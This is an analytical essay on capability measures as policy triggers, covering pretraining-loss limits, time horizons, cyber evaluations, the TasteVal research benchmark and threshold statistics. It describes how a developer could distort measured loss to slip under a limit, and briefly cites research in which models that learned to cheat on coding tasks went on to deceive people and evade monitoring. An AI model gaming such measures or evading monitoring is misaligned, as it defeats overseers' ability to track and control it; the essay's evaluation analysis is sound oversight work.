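GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15 points higher on Anthropic's capability index (AECI). GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly equal losses, with AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic chose these examples and controls the index, so the public scores are a useful check. They rank the four OpenAI models in the same order, and the intervals for o3 and GPT-4.5 are far apart.

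A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and let o3 through two months later. It might have kept letting models through for a long time. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Those two models are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

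According to KIberblick, Pachocki had already acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. He also conceded that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, that loss doesn't show which tasks a model can perform, and that the floor for loss is unknown.

Kaplan's examples also come from a period when OpenAI's loss barely changed. The four models in the table differ in loss by less than 0.03, while loss fell by about 0.14 from GPT-4o to the newest model. Differences in later training can easily outweigh differences in pretraining over such a small range, but may not over a larger one. The examples show that loss can't rank models of the same generation, but leave open whether a model with a loss of 0.69 would be more dangerous than one with 0.76.

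### How easy it is to raise the loss

Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the figure, according to oaoage's summary of his argument. Developers now want a low loss, but under a limit they would want the reported loss to stay high while the model's useful abilities improved. They could achieve this by changing the training or the format of the test.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an extreme version in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Their hypothetical model never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test makes the model's average loss infinite.

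Anyone would notice that, but a much smaller distortion would be enough. Suppose a developer trained a model to give 1% of tokens a thousandth of the probability it would otherwise give them. The loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 1000, or 0.07. A model with a true loss of 0.69, in the middle of the range that worries Pachocki, would then have a measured loss of 0.76 and look no better than one OpenAI already has. If the affected tokens were unimportant, users might never notice.

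Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data. Auditors could also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Cheating is harder to establish when the developer has a legitimate technical reason for a change that might worsen the loss, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once.

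Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives. That seems right for an honest developer under some pressure, since a benchmark score can change with the choice of tools, prompts and test conditions, while loss comes from one simple calculation. Davidmanheim also accepts that this is less reassuring if the developer is willing to sabotage the test.

### Progress under a fixed limit

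Kaplan's last objection is that if the limit stopped developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous because it can reward cheating. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the reply, points to Anthropic's November 2025 research, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

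How much could models improve with pretraining held still? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version and fitted a formula of this form:

ECI score = constant + a × loss + b × release date

The yearly gain at a fixed loss, b, was 6.9 points, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. On these figures, models with no improvement in pretraining still progressed 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). A limit on loss would therefore only about halve the speed of progress.

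Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies, particularly once a limit has changed what they work on. OpenAI's record suggests that the figure could be too low. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their public scores are 18 points apart after 11 months. That is about 20 points a year, compared with 14 for the whole industry. Reasoning training was new then and probably gave an unusually large boost, but a limit needs to withstand such boosts.

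Larsen and colleagues go further and think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then probably build more capable systems without anyone crossing the pretraining loss limit.

Developers would also keep discovering better ways to pretrain models, even if they couldn't fully use them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the problems Anthropic raised. Larsen and colleagues call the stored-up discoveries an overhang. If a company broke the agreement, or everyone relaxed it, capabilities could jump most of the way back to where they would have been without it. Someone who stole the discoveries wouldn't have to wait for either to happen. Limiting the research itself would reduce the overhang, but compliance would be much harder to check than with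 a limit on pretraining loss.

They still favour the proposal because it would buy time, they expect people to notice egregious cheating, and a first agreement could be amended. They rate it below other ways of slowing down, though, and want it combined with those. Incompleteness is a strong objection only if a loss limit would replace something better, and they think the value of having any shared standard outweighs that risk.

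### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan proposes using several measures together. oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and reports that Anthropic wants to share data with OpenAI and other developers. Anthropic had already published a set of indicators in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of its research AI performs, how well people and systems oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data.

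The measures on this list relate more directly to the dangers than loss does, but they are much less precise. A measure of overall capability would presumably resemble the AECI, and estimates of acceleration on the AECI vary widely with the assumptions. The share of research done by AI is hard even to define. The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki also asked for "other measurements" alongside perplexity. They differ mainly on whether loss should be the central measure.

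One argument for using pretraining loss as the common limit is timing. A capability index requires a finished model and test results, but a developer can monitor loss during pretraining and stop before it reaches the limit. At that point, reinforcement learning has not yet trained the model to act on what it learned in pretraining. No other measure discussed so far could trigger a commitment to halt training this early.

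A limit on loss also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when training runs get bigger. Ajeya Cotra, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, called loss "a natural metric to track and create limits around". A workable arrangement would use loss to decide whether a pretraining run may continue, and tests of the finished model to decide what happens next. That would meet Kaplan's first objection but would not address manipulation. It would reduce the incentive to shift effort into reinforcement learning only if the later tests were strict.

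### Comparing one laboratory with another

A common limit also needs a common scale, which doesn't exist yet. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code and with their own tokens, and the choice of tokens alone can change the result. Suppose two equally good models predict a passage of 3,000 characters, and the negative logarithms add up to 600 for both:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
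|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 750 | 1,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Loss per character | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a limit of 0.70 per token, B would have to stop and A could continue. Davidmanheim points out that this is a problem for the proposal, since Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Three OpenAI employees replied that the post didn't propose a specific rule and that the adjustment isn't difficult. They are right about the adjustment, which only requires dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

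Different texts are a bigger obstacle. One company's code may be more repetitive than another's, which gives it a lower floor, and a model may predict its own developer's style more easily. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Even shapes need to be compared with some care, because the slope of loss per token depends on how the text is divided into tokens. If the total in the example fell from 600 to 540 over a year, A's loss per token would fall by 0.08 and B's by 0.06, although the models had improved equally. A change of tokens does not affect ratios within one company's record, such as OpenAI's sevenfold steepening, or the date of the bend.

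To set a limit at a particular loss value, developers would need to test their models on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could assemble such a test set fairly easily. Ivanov has done something similar for open-weight models, using web pages, code and miscellaneous writing more recent than the models' training data, and adjusting for differences in how the models split text into tokens. The kind of text made little difference to the main result, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's use of code, although the scores on individual collections didn't always agree so well.

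The text would have to stay secret, since a model that had trained on it would get an artificially low loss. It would also go out of date as new models trained on more recent writing. A replacement might be easier or harder to predict, so the testers would have to run older models on it too, as with a new benchmark in Epoch AI's index. They would also have to check who wrote the text, because Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and a Claude model would probably predict code written by Claude better than a rival's model would.

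Finally, someone would have to run the test on the pretrained models before any later training. The leading companies rarely let outsiders use these models, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't say who would run the test.

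## Measures tied to one danger

Pretraining loss, time horizons and capability indices measure general AI capability, but most safety commitments concern one danger, such as hacking or biological weapons. A general measure can stand in for a danger only if the lag between the two stays steady. Suppose models become dangerous hackers a year after they reach a certain score on a general index. A government could act at that score and expect to have a year to prepare. If the lag then shrank to three months, so would the time to prepare, and the index would not show the change.

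### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives some idea of how steady these distances are. METR took nine benchmarks that had public scores and some estimate of how long each task takes people. Most published only an overall score, which isn't enough to fit both a horizon and a slope. METR therefore used the slope from its own software tasks and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave results within a factor of two of the full method, and usually within 25%.

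| Domain | 50% time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Separate method, based on time between failures | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful figure | None |

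A threshold on the software horizon could also serve for computer use, with a fixed correction, if both horizons keep growing at the same rate. At four months per doubling, the 50-fold gap between them takes just under two years to close, and METR also estimates that computer use is about two years behind. No fixed correction would work for driving, because its horizon doubles every 20 months and so grows only 2.3-fold in two years, while the software horizon grows 64-fold.

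Time horizons don't work for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolation, METR estimates that its accuracy would fall to 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. But the questions usually concern a few moments in the video, so a longer video adds little work, and the estimate doesn't mean the model could do 17 hours of work. Price was also a poor guide to difficulty on a set of freelance programming jobs, where o1's success had no significant relationship with how much the job paid.

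These figures are rough because METR had to guess how long some contest problems take, and Thomas Kwa timed himself on others. The benchmarks also favour tasks AI is good at, so the study provides little evidence about fields where AI is improving more slowly. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone who builds a time horizon in a new field plot each task's difficulty for AI against the time people need. If difficulty doesn't rise with time, the horizon has no clear meaning and shouldn't serve as a trigger.

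### Cyberattacks

Hacking suits a time horizon better because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

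AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, shows how quickly such an estimate can change. AISI estimated the horizon's doubling time at 8 months in November 2025, then in February 2026 at 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model, but two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then scored well above the trend line. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

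Software has been a good guide to the speed of this progress but a poorer guide to its level. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months over the same period. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to cyberattacks with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours on the cyberattack tasks, compared with 12 hours on METR's software tasks.

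A fourfold gap is two doublings, so on these figures cyber ability trailed software ability by about a year. The true gap could be much smaller or larger, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the ratio anywhere from under 2 to 22. Lyptus also limited each attempt to two million tokens, and a higher limit might have raised its figure.

AISI deliberately sets a similar low limit of 2.5 million tokens, since without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit helps a rate trigger by keeping results comparable over time, but it would make a level trigger fire late, because a well-funded attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulations and thinks models would probably improve with more.

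Even with the limit, AISI is running out of hard tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The tasks therefore do little to set an upper bound on the estimates, and METR's suite had the same problem that month.

### From no successes to no failures

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack. They are closer to the real danger than short tasks are, but AISI has only a few and doesn't use them to estimate time horizons. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges AISI had at the time. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other.

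AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

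A range like this can measure differences between models only within a very narrow band of capability. It couldn't distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from a much weaker model or GPT-6.2 Astra from a much stronger one. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%. A trigger on Zero Energy would still have fired clearly, because a move from 0% to 100% is too large to mistake for noise, but it would have given no warning beforehand.

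The test conditions also matter. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off and no security team watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Testing without safeguards is right for a capability trigger, because someone who steals a model can remove the safeguards. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation, since a real company might notice an intruder during the five or more hours each run took.

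The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, responded without waiting for a better measure, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

A single cyber score can also hide which skill has improved. If a new model is much better at exploiting software flaws but no better at finding them, known flaws become more dangerous and companies need to install fixes sooner. If it has improved only at finding flaws, attackers could use it to discover more unknown ones, so software makers need to find them first. A trigger based on one combined score might fire without showing which response is needed.

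The time defenders have to prepare depends partly on when comparable models become freely available, because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. At the current gap, a trigger that fires three months late leaves only about half of the preparation time.

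### TasteVal and automated research

Automated AI research is harder to test than hacking because writing code is only part of the job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that current benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and mostly leave out how researchers generate and prioritise ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure one of the missing parts, how well a model chooses experiments and learns from the results.

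Two AI agents split the work. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and the process repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI, or five days have passed. The eight tasks include choosing training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details of the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them.

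They also recruited 24 human experts to do the Researcher's job, with the same coding agent and the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. A model's score is:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed / chip time the model needed

The multiplier compares how long the expert and the model take to reach the same result. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. When their final results differ, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the times each took to reach the weaker one.

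The test covered 20 models, with six runs per task. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, o1 had 0.07 and Opus 4.8 had 0.84. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert. Each of its runs cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. Both findings can be true because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If each doubling of chip time adds one point to the expert's result, a model that finishes one point ahead could have matched the expert in half the time, so a small improvement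 in the result is a large improvement in efficiency. A trigger set to fire when the rate of progress doubles would have fired on efficiency but not on final results, although both measures come from the same runs.

TasteVal also provides the clearest evidence that a general index can become a poor measure of a particular danger. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index until December 2025, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. OpenAI's models gained 13 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. A gain of that size would make a model 1.8 times as efficient at research under the old relationship, but seven times as efficient under the new one. A threshold for automated research set on the general index in 2025 would therefore have been far too high.

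### What a ratio to humans adds

At a multiplier of 1, a laboratory would lose no efficiency on work like this by letting the model choose the experiments. An index score of 160 has no such practical interpretation. The multiplier is also a ratio scale, so "twice as efficient" is a meaningful comparison.

The number can also be used directly in estimates of how fast AI research could go, because doubling a researcher's efficiency with experiments has the same effect as doubling the computing power for experiments. Ajeya Cotra's calculation for Anthropic treats researchers' work and computing power for experiments as equally important. On that assumption, a multiplier of 2.3 would speed up overall progress by about a quarter, and a multiplier of 9 would double it, which is the condition in Anthropic's policy. Going from 2.3 to 9 takes two more doublings, or about six months at TasteVal's pace,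 with a range of three to ten months based on the confidence interval for the doubling time.

This calculation covers only the choice of experiments, and it assumes that a leading laboratory's research resembles eight small tasks. The tasks all have a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. An older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign that the trend would be slower on messier work.

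Stronger experts would lower the multipliers, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that changing the experts, tasks or time limits could also alter the doubling time. The comparison also becomes less informative once models are well ahead of the experts, because it counts how soon a model reached the expert's best result but not how far it went beyond that. Jaffe and Sherburn partly avoid this problem by comparing newer models with Opus 5.0 and then converting to human units, which is a short version of the ladder of reference models that would help an Elo rating.

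TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic tested something similar in AI safety with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of research proposals. Human researchers agreed with the preferred answer 77% of the time and models about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. If choosing problems is the bottleneck, a trigger based on TasteVal would fire too early.

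None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. A 40-hour limit on one chip probably rewards combining known methods well, so the result doesn't show that models can't invent. The experts showed better judgement about noise. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any later improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

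### Biological misuse

Human task length is much less useful for biology. The main worry is that a model could give people knowledge or advice they lack, so the quantity to measure is how much further they get with its help. The time an expert needs is a poor guide to that. An expert may answer a question in a minute after ten years of training, while a beginner might never find the answer. This would count as a one-minute task on a time horizon, although the answer could save the beginner years.

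METR's cross-domain study also supports this. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the time people needed no longer predicted which questions the best models got right. METR didn't estimate a horizon for laboratory biology and only listed ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory protocols, as something to try in future.

Testers can use a randomised trial to measure directly how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. They give one group a model, give another group only ordinary resources such as a search engine, and compare how many people in each group complete a harmless stand-in for the task. The ratio between the two groups' odds of success has no maximum, so it is an open-ended measure too.

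Such a trial needs many people. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it. With 50 people in each group, the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of 7 points, so even a doubled success rate could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably takes about 200 people per group. Recruiting and training them and running the trial could take longer than the gap between two model releases.

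Written tests are faster, but they have a maximum score, and a model can answer biology questions very well and still be much worse than an expert at working out why an experiment failed. For now, a biological trigger probably has to combine several imperfect tests with expert judgement, as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds do.

### Fit against precision

A measure built for one danger has a closer connection to that danger but usually much less data behind it:

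| Measure | Hardest tasks | Human comparison | Latest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software horizon, January 2026 | 31 of eight hours or more | Five of the 31 have measured times | 4.3 months |
| AISI's cyber horizon | 6 of eight hours or more | A few timed attempts on the six | 4.7 months |
| TasteVal | 8 in total | 24 experts | 3.0 months |

TasteVal has few tasks, but measured in months of progress, it is about as precise as the general index. Its interval for Opus 5.5 extends about one doubling, or three months of progress, in each direction. The general index, which draws on dozens of benchmarks, has an interval of about the same length for Claude Fable 5. TasteVal can be this precise with so few tasks because the capability it measures is changing so fast. If the trend slowed to one doubling every 14 months, the same error would equal more than a year of progress.

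That interval accounts only for chance variation in which tasks and runs the testers used, not for the possibility that all eight tasks are unlike the research that matters. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) faced the same problem when it assessed how the model might affect AI research. It had ten working days of access and used five tasks. METR said this work wasn't meant to verify whether the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policies.

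The measures' short histories are a more serious weakness, especially for triggers based on the rate of progress. AISI nearly halved its estimate of the cyber doubling time within three months, and TasteVal's fast trend covers less than a year. A trigger set at a cyber doubling time of six months would have fired in February 2026, and nobody could have said with much confidence whether progress had sped up or the earlier estimate had been wrong.

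General measures have a longer record, but their errors are harder to see. A one-point gain on the Epoch index came to correspond to a gain in research ability over three times as large as before. The index's error bars did not show this change, and only a direct test of research could reveal it. More data on general capability would have made the index more precise without correcting the mistake.

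A measure tied to one danger is a better trigger than an open-ended one where testers can check success and can afford to keep writing harder tasks, even if its error bars are wide. Hacking meets both conditions, and choosing experiments in AI research comes close. The expense is modest for a government. TasteVal's comparison with humans cost about $220,000 if each of its 24 experts made one attempt.

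General measures remain useful for dangers that nobody has built a test for. A jump on a general index is also a good reason to rerun the narrow cyber and research tests straight away. Zero Energy went from unsolved to solved between two OpenAI models, so a government that tested only once a year could have missed the change for months.

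## Writing a trigger on an uncertain measure

Suppose a government promises to impose stricter security rules on AI developers when a model reaches a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week. As of February 2026, METR's highest estimate was 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. The promise doesn't specify whether the estimate itself or one end of the interval has to reach 40 hours, so it would be unclear whether the government had to act.

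Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, since log₂(40/12) = 1.7. The interval itself spans 3.7 doublings. That is more than a year of progress at the November 2026 rate of 3.6 months per doubling, and more than two years at the original rate of seven months. If the interval keeps the same relative width as models improve, the choice of number makes a large difference:

| Number that has to reach 40 hours | Doublings still needed | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
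|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | None | Already fired | Already fired |
| Central estimate | 1.7 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Lower end of the interval | 3.0 | 11 months | 21 months |

### False alarms and late alarms

A rule based on the upper end fires as soon as testers can't rule out a 40-hour horizon. It rarely fires late, but it can fire because the tests are poor. Much of the 66-hour upper end for Opus 4.6, for example, reflects METR's shortage of long tasks. But the rule also gives developers who want to delay the trigger a reason to pay for better tests.

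With a rule based on the lower end, poor tests instead delay the trigger. Such a rule almost never gives a false alarm, but by the time the lower end reached 40 hours, the central estimate would be 96 hours. METR's suite couldn't have supported such a rule anyway, because it had no tasks as long as 40 hours.

Which rule is best depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, L the cost of a late one, and p the chance that the model is already past the threshold. Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is therefore better when

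p > F / (F + L)

If we read the interval as a range of probabilities, there is a 2.5% chance that the true horizon is above the upper end. Basing the trigger on the upper end therefore makes sense when a late alarm is about 39 times as bad as a false one. The central estimate makes sense when the two are equally bad, and the lower end makes sense when a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a late one.

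The upper end of the estimate's range is a reasonable basis for precautions such as more frequent testing and better records of what models do inside a company. These are cheap and the company can stop them at any time, whereas nobody can take back a stolen model. The central estimate is a better basis for a long halt to training, which is much more expensive, and developers might refuse a second halt if the first proved unnecessary. The lower end suits responses that are hard to reverse and can safely wait, such as fining a company for exceeding a legal limit.

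The trigger can also use other points in the range. If a late alarm is four times as bad as a false one, the trigger should fire when there is a 20% chance that the true horizon has passed the threshold, which means using the 80th percentile of the estimate. Assuming the upper half of the interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that value is about 25 hours for Opus 4.6, and the chance that its horizon was already past 40 hours was about 8%. Acting in February therefore made sense if a late alarm would be at least 11 times as bad as a false one.

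That 8% is probably too high if METR's own checks are right, because most reasonable changes to its method lower the estimates for recent models. METR found that fitting other curves reduces them by up to 35%. Correcting for random errors in the task lengths might reduce them by a similar amount, although METR can't rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction. METR calculates that only 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and only 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. It probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times. However, ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons.

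### Acting before the threshold

Security improvements, new laws and better monitoring all take time. If the danger begins at 40 hours and the response takes six months to put in place, a trigger at 40 hours is six months late even if the measurement is perfect. The threshold has to be lower:

threshold = danger level × 2^(−lead time / doubling time)

| Time the response needs | Threshold at 3.6 months per doubling | Threshold at 7 months per doubling |
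|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22 hours | 30 hours |
| 6 months | 13 hours | 22 hours |
| 12 months | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 months | 24 minutes | 3.7 hours |

The lead time should include every delay, not just the response. If the response takes six months, testing takes two weeks and developers use models internally for two months before releasing them, the total is eight and a half months. At the faster rate, this longer lead time lowers the threshold from 13 hours to 8.

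Assuming fast progress is safer. Suppose the response takes a year. If the government assumes 3.6 months per doubling and the true figure is seven, the four-hour trigger fires 23 months before the danger, 11 months earlier than necessary. If it assumes seven months and the true figure is 3.6, its trigger fires only six months before the danger, which leaves time for only half the response.

A four-hour trigger would have worked well. Faisal reports that in METR's November 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra could do tasks about a working week long, and Opus 4.5 had crossed the four-hour level about a year earlier, in late 2025. But in 2025 most people would have assumed a seven-month doubling time and set the threshold at 12.2 hours. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, would have set off that trigger, though the corrected estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes would not have.

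Very long lead times put the threshold in a range where the scale is unreliable. At the faster rate, a two-year lead time puts the threshold at 24 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so the date when AI crossed that threshold would mean little.

Instead of lowering the threshold, the government could act a fixed time before the trend is expected to reach 40 hours. The calculation is equivalent, but it can use the whole trend instead of one model's result. For a threshold this close, uncertainty about the current horizon adds more statistical error to the estimated date than uncertainty about the growth rate. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler describes, a factor of 2.3, moves the date by over four months at the faster rate, while a 10% error in the doubling time moves it by less than three weeks.

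Choosing the wrong trend is a bigger risk. When Cotra made her January forecast, the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026 and 40 hours around the middle of 2027. METR's results showed a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026. A government that fixed the date from that trend in January and never revised it would have been more than half a year late. Date rules are therefore best for planning work with a long lead time, such as building secure data centres, and the date should be recalculated after every new measurement.

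The other rules would also have given very different results in 2026. The upper-end rule would have fired on 20 February, when METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6. The central estimate would have reached 40 hours on the public chart around the November update, nine months later. Opus 4.6 probably had a horizon well below 40 hours, so the February trigger would have been in one sense a false alarm, but it would have given the government those nine months to prepare.

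### When nobody has a measurement

Testing causes only a small part of the delay. METR first connects the model to its tools and tries different scaffolds on a small practice set. It then makes about 1,000 runs on the main suite. These should take about a day, but often the software breaks or a task needs fixing. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. In two weeks, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by less than 10%.

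Gaps in coverage are a bigger problem. METR leaves some leading models untested and prioritizes tests that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. Its staff also expected trouble extending the chart. In an informal poll, about a dozen of them put the chance of METR publishing a comparable figure for the end of 2026 at only around 60%.

The trigger can give untested models a default value. For example, the default could be the developer's last measured horizon plus growth at the usual rate since then. Claude Opus 4.7 has no measured horizon on METR's chart and came out a little over two months after Opus 4.6, so its default would be about 18 hours. A developer that thought this was too high could have the model tested.

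An alternative is to convert a score from the Epoch Capabilities Index, as in the projection that Naam criticises, but this conversion adds its own error.

The trigger also needs a rule for results above the measurable range. In May, METR could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Treating this as a crossing could fire a 40-hour trigger several months early, and ignoring it could leave the trigger unable to fire. A better rule would set a deadline for a new test and treat the threshold as crossed if the test isn't done by then. METR's next results took more than six months, but at the faster rate a horizon grows from 16 to 40 hours (1.3 doublings) in just under five months, so the deadline should be well short of that.

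METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public, so even a complete public chart would leave out the models that developers keep to themselves. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading AI developers), points out that some dangers arise before release. A model that acts on its own could cause harm inside the company, and thieves could steal a model during training. A trigger for such dangers should apply to the strongest model in internal use, from the day most staff can use it. METR used that date for unreleased models at Anthropic.

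Confidentiality need not prevent this. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. An evaluator with similar rights could publish whether a model had crossed the threshold. Outsiders would have to trust the evaluator, but they would at least know whether the developer had to act.

### When the tests change

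A trigger may last for years, while the suite behind it may need replacing within months. When METR introduced its larger suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on the old chart. Some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to their scaffolds, and others had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR gives both sets of estimates for five models released in 2025:

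| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The geometric mean of these changes is a 23% increase. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a 40-hour threshold on the old suite would equal 49 hours on the new one. The difference is about a month of progress, which is small compared with the interval for any one model. But the conversion is rough, because the changes range from 7% to 55% and none of these models had a horizon near 40 hours.

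Whether the threshold should move depends on why the government chose it. If it cares about a week of human work itself, it should keep 40 hours and accept the better measurement. If it wants to act when models are a certain distance beyond today's, it can define the threshold relative to a reference model. Forty hours is 2.9 doublings above Opus 4.5, and changing the suite affects that distance less than it affects the number of hours. Testers would then have to keep access to the reference model and run it on each new suite.

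Each new suite should share some tasks with the old one, and testers should change one thing at a time. When METR changed its testing software in January, it compared the old and new software on both sets of tasks and found very small differences on the new set. Without these checks, nobody could have told how much of the change in horizons came from the tasks.

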